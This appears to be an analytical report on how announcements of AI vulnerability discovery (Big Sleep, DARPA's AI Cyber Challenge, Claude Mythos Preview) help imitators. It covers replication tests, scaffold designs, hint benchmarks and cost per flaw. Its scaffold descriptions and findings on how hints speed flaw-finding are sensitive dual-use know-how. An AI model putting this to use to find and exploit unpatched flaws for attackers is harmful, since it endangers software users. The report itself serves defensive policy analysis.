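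Cottier estimates that without the GPT-3 paper and the earlier research behind it, another developer would have needed six more months to make the discovery, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. A senior author on the Gopher paper told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. But DeepMind seems to have been working on Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 became public, and a former Google engineer found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising.

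Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up imitation, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. Search interest stayed low for about seven weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out, so most of that publicity didn't come from the paper. Interest soared in July 2020, when early users began posting demonstrations such as GPT-3 writing working code.

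Published details saved less time. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's training settings shortened EleutherAI's project by about a month, and that publishing all such settings saves a replicator around 8 per cent of the computing cost. The lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. These are rough estimates from a few cases, and Cottier warns that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

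They also can't fully separate the effect of learning that GPT-3 worked from the effect of learning how it was built. The paper revealed both at once, and the main method was to make a known kind of model much bigger, so anyone who heard that GPT-3 worked had also heard most of the method. Meanwhile, imitation was getting cheaper. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million by Cottier's estimate, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's, partly because chips had improved and partly because more knowledge and software had become public.

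Cottier expected the leading developers to become more secretive, and OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 did leave out the model's size and training method. Competitors still released comparable models within about a year. Anyone can now download models much stronger than GPT-3, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months.

### From four precedents to AI bug-finding

Learning that something exists or is possible has helped others pursue it. After 25 years without a public discovery, someone found Kaminsky's DNS flaw within about two days of hearing that it existed, and GPT-3 strengthened the case inside DeepMind for building a larger model. How much the news helped depended on what the followers still lacked. A DNS researcher could test a guess on an ordinary computer, but the Soviet Union had to build an industry to make an atomic bomb.

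Averaging such cases can't give a typical figure for AI. They are famous partly because someone acted on the news, and histories rarely include announcements that nobody acted on. In each case, other information also arrived with or before the news, from a patch, a diagram, a spy or a research paper. Measuring the effect for AI bug-finding would require comparing similar searchers, some with the hint and some without.

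## What the Big Sleep, AI Cyber Challenge and Mythos announcements disclosed

Google, DARPA and Anthropic all announced that AI could find serious flaws in real software. They revealed very different amounts about how the AI found the flaws, where the flaws were and what the search cost. DARPA's competition also influenced Google, which picked the target for Big Sleep's first published success after a team in the competition had found a flaw in the same program.

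### Big Sleep's first flaw

Google DeepMind and Project Zero built the AI agent Big Sleep. In November 2024 Project Zero announced that the agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside a huge number of other programs. The flaw could make SQLite write outside the memory reserved for its data, and Google thought an attacker could probably exploit it. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

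An engineer could have rebuilt much of the method from the post. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent the text of a change and the programmer's note about it. The agent then searched the current code for related, unfixed mistakes. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Similar mistakes often occur elsewhere in the code, so a recent fix is a good starting point, and it gives the model a much narrower task than finding any flaw at all. The flaw found in the successful run was only loosely related to the starting change. The agent began with a large change, followed one suspicion and ended up triggering a slightly different mistake.

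Google also named the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside developers could already use. It described some of the agent's tools, such as a debugger, and published excerpts from the agent's log. Rivals therefore had access to the main component and a description of how it was used. Attackers were already doing variant analysis by hand, according to the team, so they learned mainly that a language model could do part of the work.

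The post was weaker evidence that AI could beat older methods. The team ran a well-known fuzzer, AFL, on SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. But AFL copes badly with text-based input, because most of what it generates is invalid and SQLite rejects it. Earlier public fuzzing had missed the flaw because one setup left out the part of SQLite that contained it and another used an older version of the code. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. A sceptical rival had reason to raise its estimate of p, the chance that AI bug-finding would work, only slightly.

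Google described one successful run but didn't say how many runs had failed or what any run cost, so readers couldn't tell how many attempts the agent had needed.

Google's Big Sleep team published the faulty lines of code and an input that crashed the program. This would be reckless for most flaws, but here the details were of almost no use to attackers because SQLite's developers had fixed the mistake in early October, on the day they heard about it and before it reached an official release. Google intended the method to spread, and the team wrote that it wanted to keep the gap between public and private research as small as possible.

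The choice of SQLite shows that disclosing a flaw's location can help even someone looking for a different flaw. In August 2024 Team Atlanta, a competitor in the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, found a flaw in SQLite. The Big Sleep team wrote that this find inspired it to look for a more serious one in the same program, and it reported its own flaw about two months later. A very capable team therefore found a second flaw after learning where the first one was, although Project Zero's policy treats such news as little help to attackers. SQLite was an obvious target anyway, so the news may have saved the team only the time needed to choose a program.

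### A second SQLite flaw, without the method

Eight months later, Google made a bolder claim but explained far less. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that only attackers had known about and were about to use. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. He explained only that Google had combined Big Sleep with threat intelligence, meaning information about what attackers are doing.

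A Google spokesperson gave a few more details in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's intelligence staff had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't identify the flaw involved. They passed these "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google wouldn't identify the attackers or the indicators.

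Without the indicators, nobody outside Google can judge how impressive the result was. If they pointed to SQLite, Big Sleep had to search only one program, or perhaps one part of it, which is much easier than searching with no particular product identified. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google also refused its request for technical details. SecurityWeek could find no reports of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in a real attack, and CISA's incomplete list of exploited vulnerabilities had none. This is consistent with Google's claim to have acted before the attack, but readers had nothing to check that claim against.

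Google's silence probably did little to hinder rivals, because the 2024 post had already described Big Sleep's basic method. It also hid little about the flaw, because SQLite's developers had released the patch in late June, at least two weeks before the announcement, and SecurityWeek could already name the type of mistake, a miscount that corrupts memory. The silence mainly protected what Google knew about the attackers, since a group that learns which traces exposed it can stop leaving them. The announcement still revealed to that group that Google had noticed its preparations.

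### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. In the final, each team's cyber reasoning system ran for about 143 hours, and the rules forbade human help. Zhang and colleagues put each team's budget for this round at $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

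The AI Cyber Challenge organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. DARPA (2025) promised in its scoring guide to keep these flaws out of the public code and to report any real flaws found to the maintainers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on historical flaws but making them new so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data.

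Each scored project came with fuzzing harnesses, which are small programs that feed input to a chosen part of the software. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered the flaw through a harness. Some challenges covered an entire project, while others covered a recent change to the code, for which the system was given the changed lines.

A proven flaw earned up to two points and a working patch up to six. Late submissions earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The systems also earned points for judging whether bug reports from other tools were correct, and for linking findings about the same flaw. DARPA weighted the scores this way to reward repair, so a team could not win just by building the best flaw-finder.

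DARPA knew how many flaws it had planted, so it could report how many the systems missed, which Google and Anthropic could not do because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Publishing the location of a planted flaw also endangers no one, because no one outside the competition runs the altered copy, so the results could prove the systems' ability without revealing a flaw in software that people use.

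### What the results proved

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37 and 25 per cent. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which would have made the share found 77 per cent, and later corrected the number to 63.

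No single system matched the combined figures. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company whose system came second, reports that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19. The combined figures are still the relevant ones, because the public can now run all seven systems.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues, working from the organisers' database, count 25 flaws and 12 patches. These real flaws matter because the planted ones could be dismissed as artificially easy, with some justification. The organisers made some of them easy on purpose, to test patching instead of discovery. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the harnesses they knew to be vulnerable, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

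The systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of this advantage, because nearly every team used the same basic fuzzing, and one team that added only language models to it also found flaws the fuzzer had missed. For example, the models could work out what a complicated file format required and write an input that the program would accept. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in the challenges that showed which code had changed. Those challenges contained fewer than half of all planted flaws, so the hint about location seems to have helped, although they also differed from the other challenges in other ways.

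Reliability mattered more than technical sophistication in deciding who won. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, and gained most of its lead in the later phases, after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped working. Theori, an American and South Korean security company, fell from second place to third because of penalties for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the competition's logs support their account of the breakdowns.

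This is useful to an imitator because it means the obstacle was mostly ordinary engineering, such as coping with full disks and slow builds, rather than a clever technique that only one team knew. It also means the published code saves an imitator much of the hard work.

In the main follow-up, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software already in use, with at most $10,000 for any one project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the data-storage tool Redis, and had earned $830,000. The teams had to modify their systems first, because real projects have less predictable inputs and their maintainers need reports that a person can read. The follow-up largely showed that the systems were ready for real flaws, which their earlier success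 against planted flaws had not established.

### The price of a search

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. It didn't define "task". Trail of Bits published each team's spending, which totals about $355,000 for all seven teams. That is roughly $1,060 per team for each of the 48 scored challenges, so DARPA's "task" seems to be much smaller than a challenge.

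The cost per flaw is more useful to a reader deciding whether to copy the systems. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 in the final and found 28 planted flaws, or about $1,400 per flaw, including the cost of writing patches. Other users could pay more because real software isn't guaranteed to contain a flaw.

Neither figure includes development costs. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final, and the competition's prizes totaled more than $29 million. Publishing the code cut everyone else's cost of building a system, c in the investment model, from millions of dollars to the cost of installing and adapting one.

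### Giving away the code

The finalists had agreed to this release in advance. DARPA wanted defenders to have the tools immediately and published four of the seven systems on 8 August 2025, the day it announced the winners. It planned to release the other three later that month, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and has since confirmed that all seven are public. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* also includes the competition's infrastructure, challenges and a benchmark for comparing models.

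DARPA planned to release the challenge projects and competition data in October, "pending disclosure to maintainers". The organisers could publish the method at once because it exposed no particular user, but the data might have shown attackers where to find real, unpatched flaws.

How much the code helps a stranger is less certain. Trail of Bits says anyone can download its system, Buttercup, and run it on a laptop. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists designed their systems for large cloud clusters with generous budgets, and that small teams need something lighter. Nearly all the systems also rely on commercial language models, whose owners can refuse suspicious customers. An attacker could switch to an open-weight model, but the competition didn't show how well that would work, because only one team used such a model in the final.

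These obstacles apply to defenders too. A volunteer maintainer may lack the cloud budget that a well-funded criminal group may have. DARPA bet that defenders would benefit more, partly because the systems write patches as well as find flaws, and the patch-writing code is of little use to an attacker.

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger set of findings but released much less. It launched a programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), to give Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, before anyone else had a model like it. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available.

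Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws and could turn flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues compared it with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws that Mozilla had already patched in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit by morning. If that is typical, the number of people who can mount such an attack depends mainly on how many can use the model.

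Two other disclosures may have been more useful to rival developers than any of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for these skills, and that they had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Competitors could infer that they needed no special data or technique, and that their own next models would probably acquire the same ability. The announcement may therefore not have brought the ability forward much, since a company already trying to build a model that was better at coding would have reached it anyway, though the news could have led it to test for the skill sooner.

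The researchers also recommended that defenders start using publicly available models immediately. They had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with Opus 4.6, and they expected that many organisations could find hundreds by running current public models on their own code. Attackers could read the same advice. Withholding Mythos Preview did more to keep people from building exploits than from finding flaws, because Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but almost always failed to exploit them.

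Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, disclosed that staff first had general access to an early version on 24 February. Competitors could calculate from this that Anthropic had used the model internally for six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic added that its safety policy hadn't required it to restrict the model. Because the decision was voluntary, rivals had no assurance that Anthropic or anyone else would do the same next time.

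### The scaffold, the showcase flaws and the costs

Carlini and colleagues described their simple scaffold in enough detail for others to copy it. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, in the same arrangement as in earlier work on weaker models. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the researchers then sent copies of the model to search the files, starting with the highest-rated. Since the arrangement hadn't changed, nearly all the difference from the earlier results came from the model, which outsiders couldn't get. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce some of the findings with weaker models.

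The researchers named only a few flaws, and chose ones that the maintainers had already patched:

| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine remotely | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Take full control of some servers | Not given, but the model took several hours |
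| FFmpeg, which decodes video | 16 years | Crash the program; a useful attack would be difficult | About $10,000 for several hundred runs, which also found other flaws |

The flaws' ages gave readers reason to doubt that well-tested software has few flaws left to find. Experts had examined this code for years, and automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. But a flaw's age doesn't indicate its severity, and the FFmpeg flaw was the least dangerous of the three.

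For these flaws Anthropic explained the mistake in the code at length, and for FreeBSD it also outlined the exploit. It published fuller accounts of how the model had exploited two older flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini and colleagues argued that this added no risk, because patches had been available for over a year and the exploits needed a setting that most well-secured machines disable. But the accounts also disclosed that the model had started from little more than a CVE number and a reference to the patch, and that one of the exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Readers could infer that installing updates only once a month had become riskier.

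Anthropic put the cost of the OpenBSD search at about $20 a run, but that was for a model it owned, and it excludes the cost of training. Partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output once their credits ran out (a token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word). Even so, $20,000 for a thorough search of an operating system is less than many companies pay a security consultant for a few weeks' work, so the published cost would have encouraged well-funded readers far more than it discouraged them.

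### The 99 per cent that Anthropic withheld

Carlini and colleagues said they couldn't describe over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities they had found because these were still unpatched. For a few, they published hash commitments, short fingerprints that would let them prove later that the documents had existed. They also partly described some, including a memory flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers of a cloud service separate from one another. Anthropic withheld the product's name but revealed that it was written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent such flaws. Few products of this kind fit that description, so even an anonymous example can narrow an attacker's search.

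Anthropic protected users by withholding so much, but this also made its main claim hard to check. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, searched the public records and found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. This was weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because an unpatched flaw usually has no public record, but it shows how little evidence outsiders had. A sceptical competitor could reasonably have believed that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws while doubting the number Anthropic claimed.

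In May, the first progress update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found over ten thousand severe flaws in their own software, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. In open-source projects, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as severe. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated severe and confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were both real and severe. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the larger sample suggests that readers of the April announcement should have discounted the number of severe flaws by about a third.

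The stock of withheld findings has grown since then. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629. It had reported 1,596 in May, so it reported about 3,500 more in just over five months, while the list of possible flaws grew by almost 15,000. The November figures also include findings by other Claude models, though. Human review is the main bottleneck, and many of the possible flaws may turn out to be minor or false.

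Attackers can therefore learn from the dashboard that thousands of flaws in open-source software remain unpatched, but not where they are. Anthropic names a project only when the disclosure period for a flaw has ended. In June, however, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had added nothing to its list of published findings for almost three weeks, and that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without appearing. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in such data, but the omissions were easy to verify. The FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing from the list at the time, and Anthropic has since added it.

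Anthropic has also shared some of its tools, on stricter terms than DARPA did. In May it offered security teams at qualifying customers the software that it and its partners had used to map a program, divide up the search and sort the results. Teams have to request the software, which gives Anthropic a chance to turn away attackers. The DARPA finalists had already published complete systems that do a similar job, which limits how much this restriction protects.

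### The three compared

Rivals needed different resources to match each announced result. Matching the first flaw Big Sleep found took mainly some engineering time. After the AI Cyber Challenge, a rival needed computing power and access to a good language model. To match Mythos Preview, it had to build a comparable model, which only a few companies could attempt.

If imitators mostly need the method, DARPA's release should have helped them most, because it included working code. If they mostly need convincing that the effort is worthwhile, the Mythos announcement should have had the larger effect despite its missing details. Comparing what happened after each announcement is only a rough test, because far more people heard about Mythos Preview and the models sold to the public were much better by 2026 than in 2024.

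| Information | Big Sleep | AI Cyber Challenge | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | One exploitable flaw in SQLite in 2024; in 2025, a second that attackers were preparing to use | 54 of 63 planted flaws, plus 18 real ones by DARPA's count; 83 more real flaws by March 2026 | Thousands of severe flaws, some in every major operating system and browser, and working exploits |
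| Method | Nearly complete in 2024, including the model's name; almost nothing in 2025 | Full source code of all seven systems | Simple scaffold described; model restricted to partners |
| Location | SQLite both times | Planted flaws in altered copies only; real flaws private until maintainers had heard | A few patched products named; nearly all others secret |
| Cost | None given | About $152 per task, and total spending by team | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD, about $10,000 for FFmpeg, under $2,000 for one Linux exploit |
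| Details of the flaw | Faulty code and crashing input in 2024, after a fix before release; no technical account in 2025 | Planted flaws open to the public; real flaws reported to maintainers first | Long explanations of a few patched flaws; over 99 per cent withheld at launch |

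## Controlled tests of how much a hint helps

Researchers can give an AI model some code with a hint, start the same model afresh without the hint, and count how often it finds the flaw each way. They can't run this comparison on historical cases. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was useful for such tests because it explained a few patched flaws in public software at length. Other groups soon tested publicly available models on those flaws. Few of them tested models both with and without a hint, so readers often have to estimate a hint's effect by comparing results from different groups.

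### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and fixing flaws, published the first test within two days of the announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE founder Fort, argued that the scaffold and the expertise built into it matter more than the model. Fort has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort isolated the faulty function and gave it to eight small or cheap models. Fort explained in the prompt that the function handles login credentials arriving over the network, and that the sender chooses the value of a particular length field. Each model answered once, with no tools. All eight detected that the function copies the credentials into a fixed-size space without checking that they fit. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

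These models had received much more than the news that a flaw existed. Their input identified the function that contained it, and the remark about the length field nearly revealed the mistake.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. It occurs when the difference between two numbers becomes so large that the computer misjudges which is bigger. Fort again supplied the function and asked each model once. The prompts in these tests often contained hints, and Fort's example, "consider wraparound behavior", is directly relevant to this kind of mistake. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, classified the OpenBSD code as secure. One success in one attempt gives little idea of how often GPT-OSS-120b would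 succeed.

Fort then asked the models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Fort credited them with noticing that two of the system's usual protections would not help, but the prompt had already stated both facts, so the models were partly repeating it. None proposed Mythos Preview's method of fitting a large attack into a small space. Several suggested other methods, which Fort did not try.

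Because the models received the right function, often with a hint, Fort calls their results an "upper bound" on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The experiments don't show that open models can find the FreeBSD flaw and turn it into an attack on their own, and Fort doesn't dispute that Mythos Preview is very capable.

Many readers drew a stronger conclusion from the test. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sceptics widely cited it as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, expressed the same view, although the article allows that Mythos Preview may still be better at building exploits.

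### Sensitivity and false alarms

After Fort's article came out, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the patched FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test and repeated it with most of the other models, usually running each one three times on the flawed version and three times on the patched one.

The models flagged the flawed function in all 20 runs, a sensitivity (the share of flawed code flagged) of 100 per cent. They also flagged the patched function in 13 of 19 runs, a false-positive rate (the share of sound code flagged) of 68 per cent. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 got the patched code wrong every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b always got it right. The 8 out of 8 score on the flawed code means little without the test on patched code, because a model that answered "flawed" to everything would also have passed.

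If Quillpage has 1,000 functions and one contains a flaw of this kind, models with these rates would flag the flawed function along with about 680 sound ones, and somebody would have to check them all. The real burden would probably be lighter, because most ordinary functions look much less like a flawed function than a patched one does. If Larkfield has announced which function is at fault, an imitator can ignore the other 999 and any false alarms about them. Naming the exact place therefore helps people with poor detectors most.

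In *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner that examines one whole file at a time rather than an isolated function. One request to a cheap model produces a briefing on the file, and a second looks for flaws. Further requests review each candidate several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence. Across six models with three runs each on the 1,653-line FreeBSD file, the scanner reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the vulnerable version and in 1 of 18 on the patched version.

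Sensitivity was lower than in the first test, but nearly all the false reports of this flaw disappeared. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the second figure excludes any other false alarms in the file. When AISLE later scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and the company closely examined only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores.

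The results also depend on which flaw is tested. Fort tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort published model-by-model results for the one the scanner detected best.

### When the model knows only the file

Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, tested two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how they used an open-source coding agent to examine files known to contain a flaw. The model first divided the file into chunks. A separate copy then examined each chunk and could consult any other file in the project. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. Vidoc stresses that the model chose these divisions in its planning step, so nobody steered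 it towards the right lines.

Each model tried to find each flaw three times. Both found the FreeBSD flaw in every run, as well as a mistake in how the encryption library Botan decides which certificates to trust. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, another encryption library. In the best wolfSSL attempt, the model found the right code and identified that a check was missing, but it was wrong about which check and so misjudged what an attacker could do.

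Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc did not try to build exploits, and its article doesn't count the false alarms from the other chunks, so the results measure only the share of real flaws detected.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a stricter test at University College London. They selected six publicly patched flaws that were, or very probably were, ones Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview. Three models each received the right file or files and tried to find each flaw three times, for 54 attempts in total. The prompts gave no information about the cause. The models could read the source code but had no crash test like the one in Anthropic's scaffold. An attempt succeeded only if it identified the intended flaw's location, cause, trigger and likely effect.

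Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded, five by GPT-5.5, one by a Claude model and none by Kimi K2. Four of the successes were on FreeBSD, and all nine OpenBSD attempts failed. The models submitted 53 candidate flaws in total, but they tended to settle early on something plausible elsewhere in the file. A few of those candidates may be real flaws, since David and Gervais checked only whether each one matched a known target.

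The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier in its methods section dates from May 2025 and belongs to Claude Opus 4. The study may therefore understate what a 2026 Claude model would do.

Kimi K2 took part in both this study and AISLE's first test. Given the isolated FreeBSD function and the remark about the length field, it found the flaw every time. Given the whole files and no hint, it missed the flaw all three times and suggested other mistakes nearby. The hint and the smaller amount of code together seem to explain the difference, but the comparison can't separate their effects, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

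### A search of about 50 files

An attacker who knows only roughly where to look has to search many files. *System Over Model, Tested*, from the security blog clearbluejar, describes a test of that situation with AISLE's scanner. The blog's author, who teaches a course on this kind of work, scanned the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, which has about 50 files and 20,000 lines of code. The two open-weight models in the test, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b, each run on a single consumer graphics card.

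Neither first run reported the flaw. Gemma produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived review. The flaw wasn't among the 157 because the model had described a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b's 173 candidates included the flaw, but three rounds of review rated it uncertain, valid and uncertain, and the scanner dropped it. Another 21 reports survived.

The author nearly concluded that the models weren't good enough, then repeated the steps that had failed. Gemma found the flaw in 17 out of 17 new scans of the vulnerable file. GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. The scanner handles each file almost independently, so these repeats are a fair guide to how often a wider search would catch this flaw, even though neither searched all 50 files again.

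Repeating a review is a cheap way to raise the chance of catching a flaw. If each run catches the flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent, all k runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. At GPT-OSS-20b's detection rate of 11 in 14, a single review misses the flaw 21 per cent of the time, two reviews both miss it about 5 per cent of the time, and three all miss it about 1 per cent of the time. All of clearbluejar's experiments, including the failures, cost about $12.

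False alarms were the harder problem to fix, and repeated runs make it worse because each one can add more. The author checked by hand all 30 of Gemma's reports that had passed several rounds of automatic review. Only one described a real defect, and it was unrelated to the announced flaw.

The author then added another checking stage, again using the same model, which traced each reported mistake to see whether an attacker could reach that code and control the data involved. This cut Gemma's 30 reports to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. Since the announced flaw wasn't among Gemma's 30, the author fed it to the new stage separately, and the stage kept it in all five tries. The extra check can therefore remove most false reports without losing this flaw. But the author designed it already knowing the flaw, and hasn't shown a single run that goes from 50 files to a short list containing it.

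### Someone had already found the needle

AISLE's first test gave the models the flawed code and asked them to assess it. Most of the difficulty of finding a flaw in a large program may lie in choosing which of thousands of functions to examine, and Fort had already made that choice for the models. The tests of the two best-known flaws give this objection some support.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenBSD flaw found |
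|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with hints | By 8 of 8 models | Fully by 1 of 8 models |
| Fort, second test | The right file, examined by a scanner | In 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model divided into chunks | In 6 of 6 runs | In 3 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | The right file or files, undivided | In 4 of 9 attempts | In 0 of 9 attempts |
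| clearbluejar | About 50 files, examined by Fort's scanner | In 0 of 2 first runs | Not tested |

The tests used different models and prompts, so the table can't show exactly how much losing the hint matters. It does suggest that naming a file helps much less than naming a function. In most of these files, knowing only the file name still leaves thousands of lines to search.

Fort replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search by itself, as Anthropic's did by ranking the files before searching them. Vidoc's results support this, because Opus 4.6 was not told which part of the OpenBSD file was faulty and examined every part, including the faulty one. A scaffold can also supply some hints without being given the flaw's location. For example, adding "consider wraparound" to the instructions for every function in a program takes very little effort.

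The reply is convincing about sensitivity but less so about the total work. A scaffold that checks every function will show the model the right one along with all the wrong ones, and the models in these tests were bad at dismissing wrong ones. Clearbluejar's first Gemma run produced 30 reports from about 50 files. If that rate were typical, the FreeBSD kernel's 35,000 files would yield about 21,000 reports. Fort's scan of the kernel, with a different model, left only hundreds, so better filtering can evidently reduce the problem greatly. Someone still has to build that filtering, but an announcement that names the function makes it unnecessary for that one flaw.

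All these replications also leave untested the ability that worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could turn flaws into complete attacks. Testing whether GPT-OSS-20b can recognise a faulty function provides little evidence of whether it can build such an attack.

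### Benchmarks that vary the hint

Benchmarks come closer to a controlled experiment, because the same agent can attempt the same flaws with different amounts of help. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects and defined four levels:

- At level 0, the agent gets only the vulnerable code.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw.
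- Level 2 adds a record of the crash, which shows the functions and lines involved.
- Level 3 adds the patch.

The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version and leaves the patched one running.

An agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 per cent of the flaws at level 0. At level 1, which added a description of the flaw, it succeeded on about 9.4 per cent, 2.7 times as many. The descriptions had a median length of 24 words and typically gave the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Adding the crash record and the patch raised the success rate considerably further. GPT-5, the best model in the study, reached 22 per cent at level 1.

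*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, with up to three attempts at each task. The agents found between 0 and 12.5 per cent of the flaws when given no information about them, and exploited between 32.5 and 67.5 per cent when given the full original report. For the exploit task, they also received the test that the exploit had to pass and any other data it needed, so the report alone may not account for the whole difference.

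Between these extremes, BountyBench had a setting that named only the general category of weakness, such as a missing permission check. That nearly doubled the combined value of the flaws the agents found, from $9,700 to $18,705. But fewer than 1,000 such categories exist, and an attacker without the hint could tell an agent to try them all, so naming the category only saves that attacker money.

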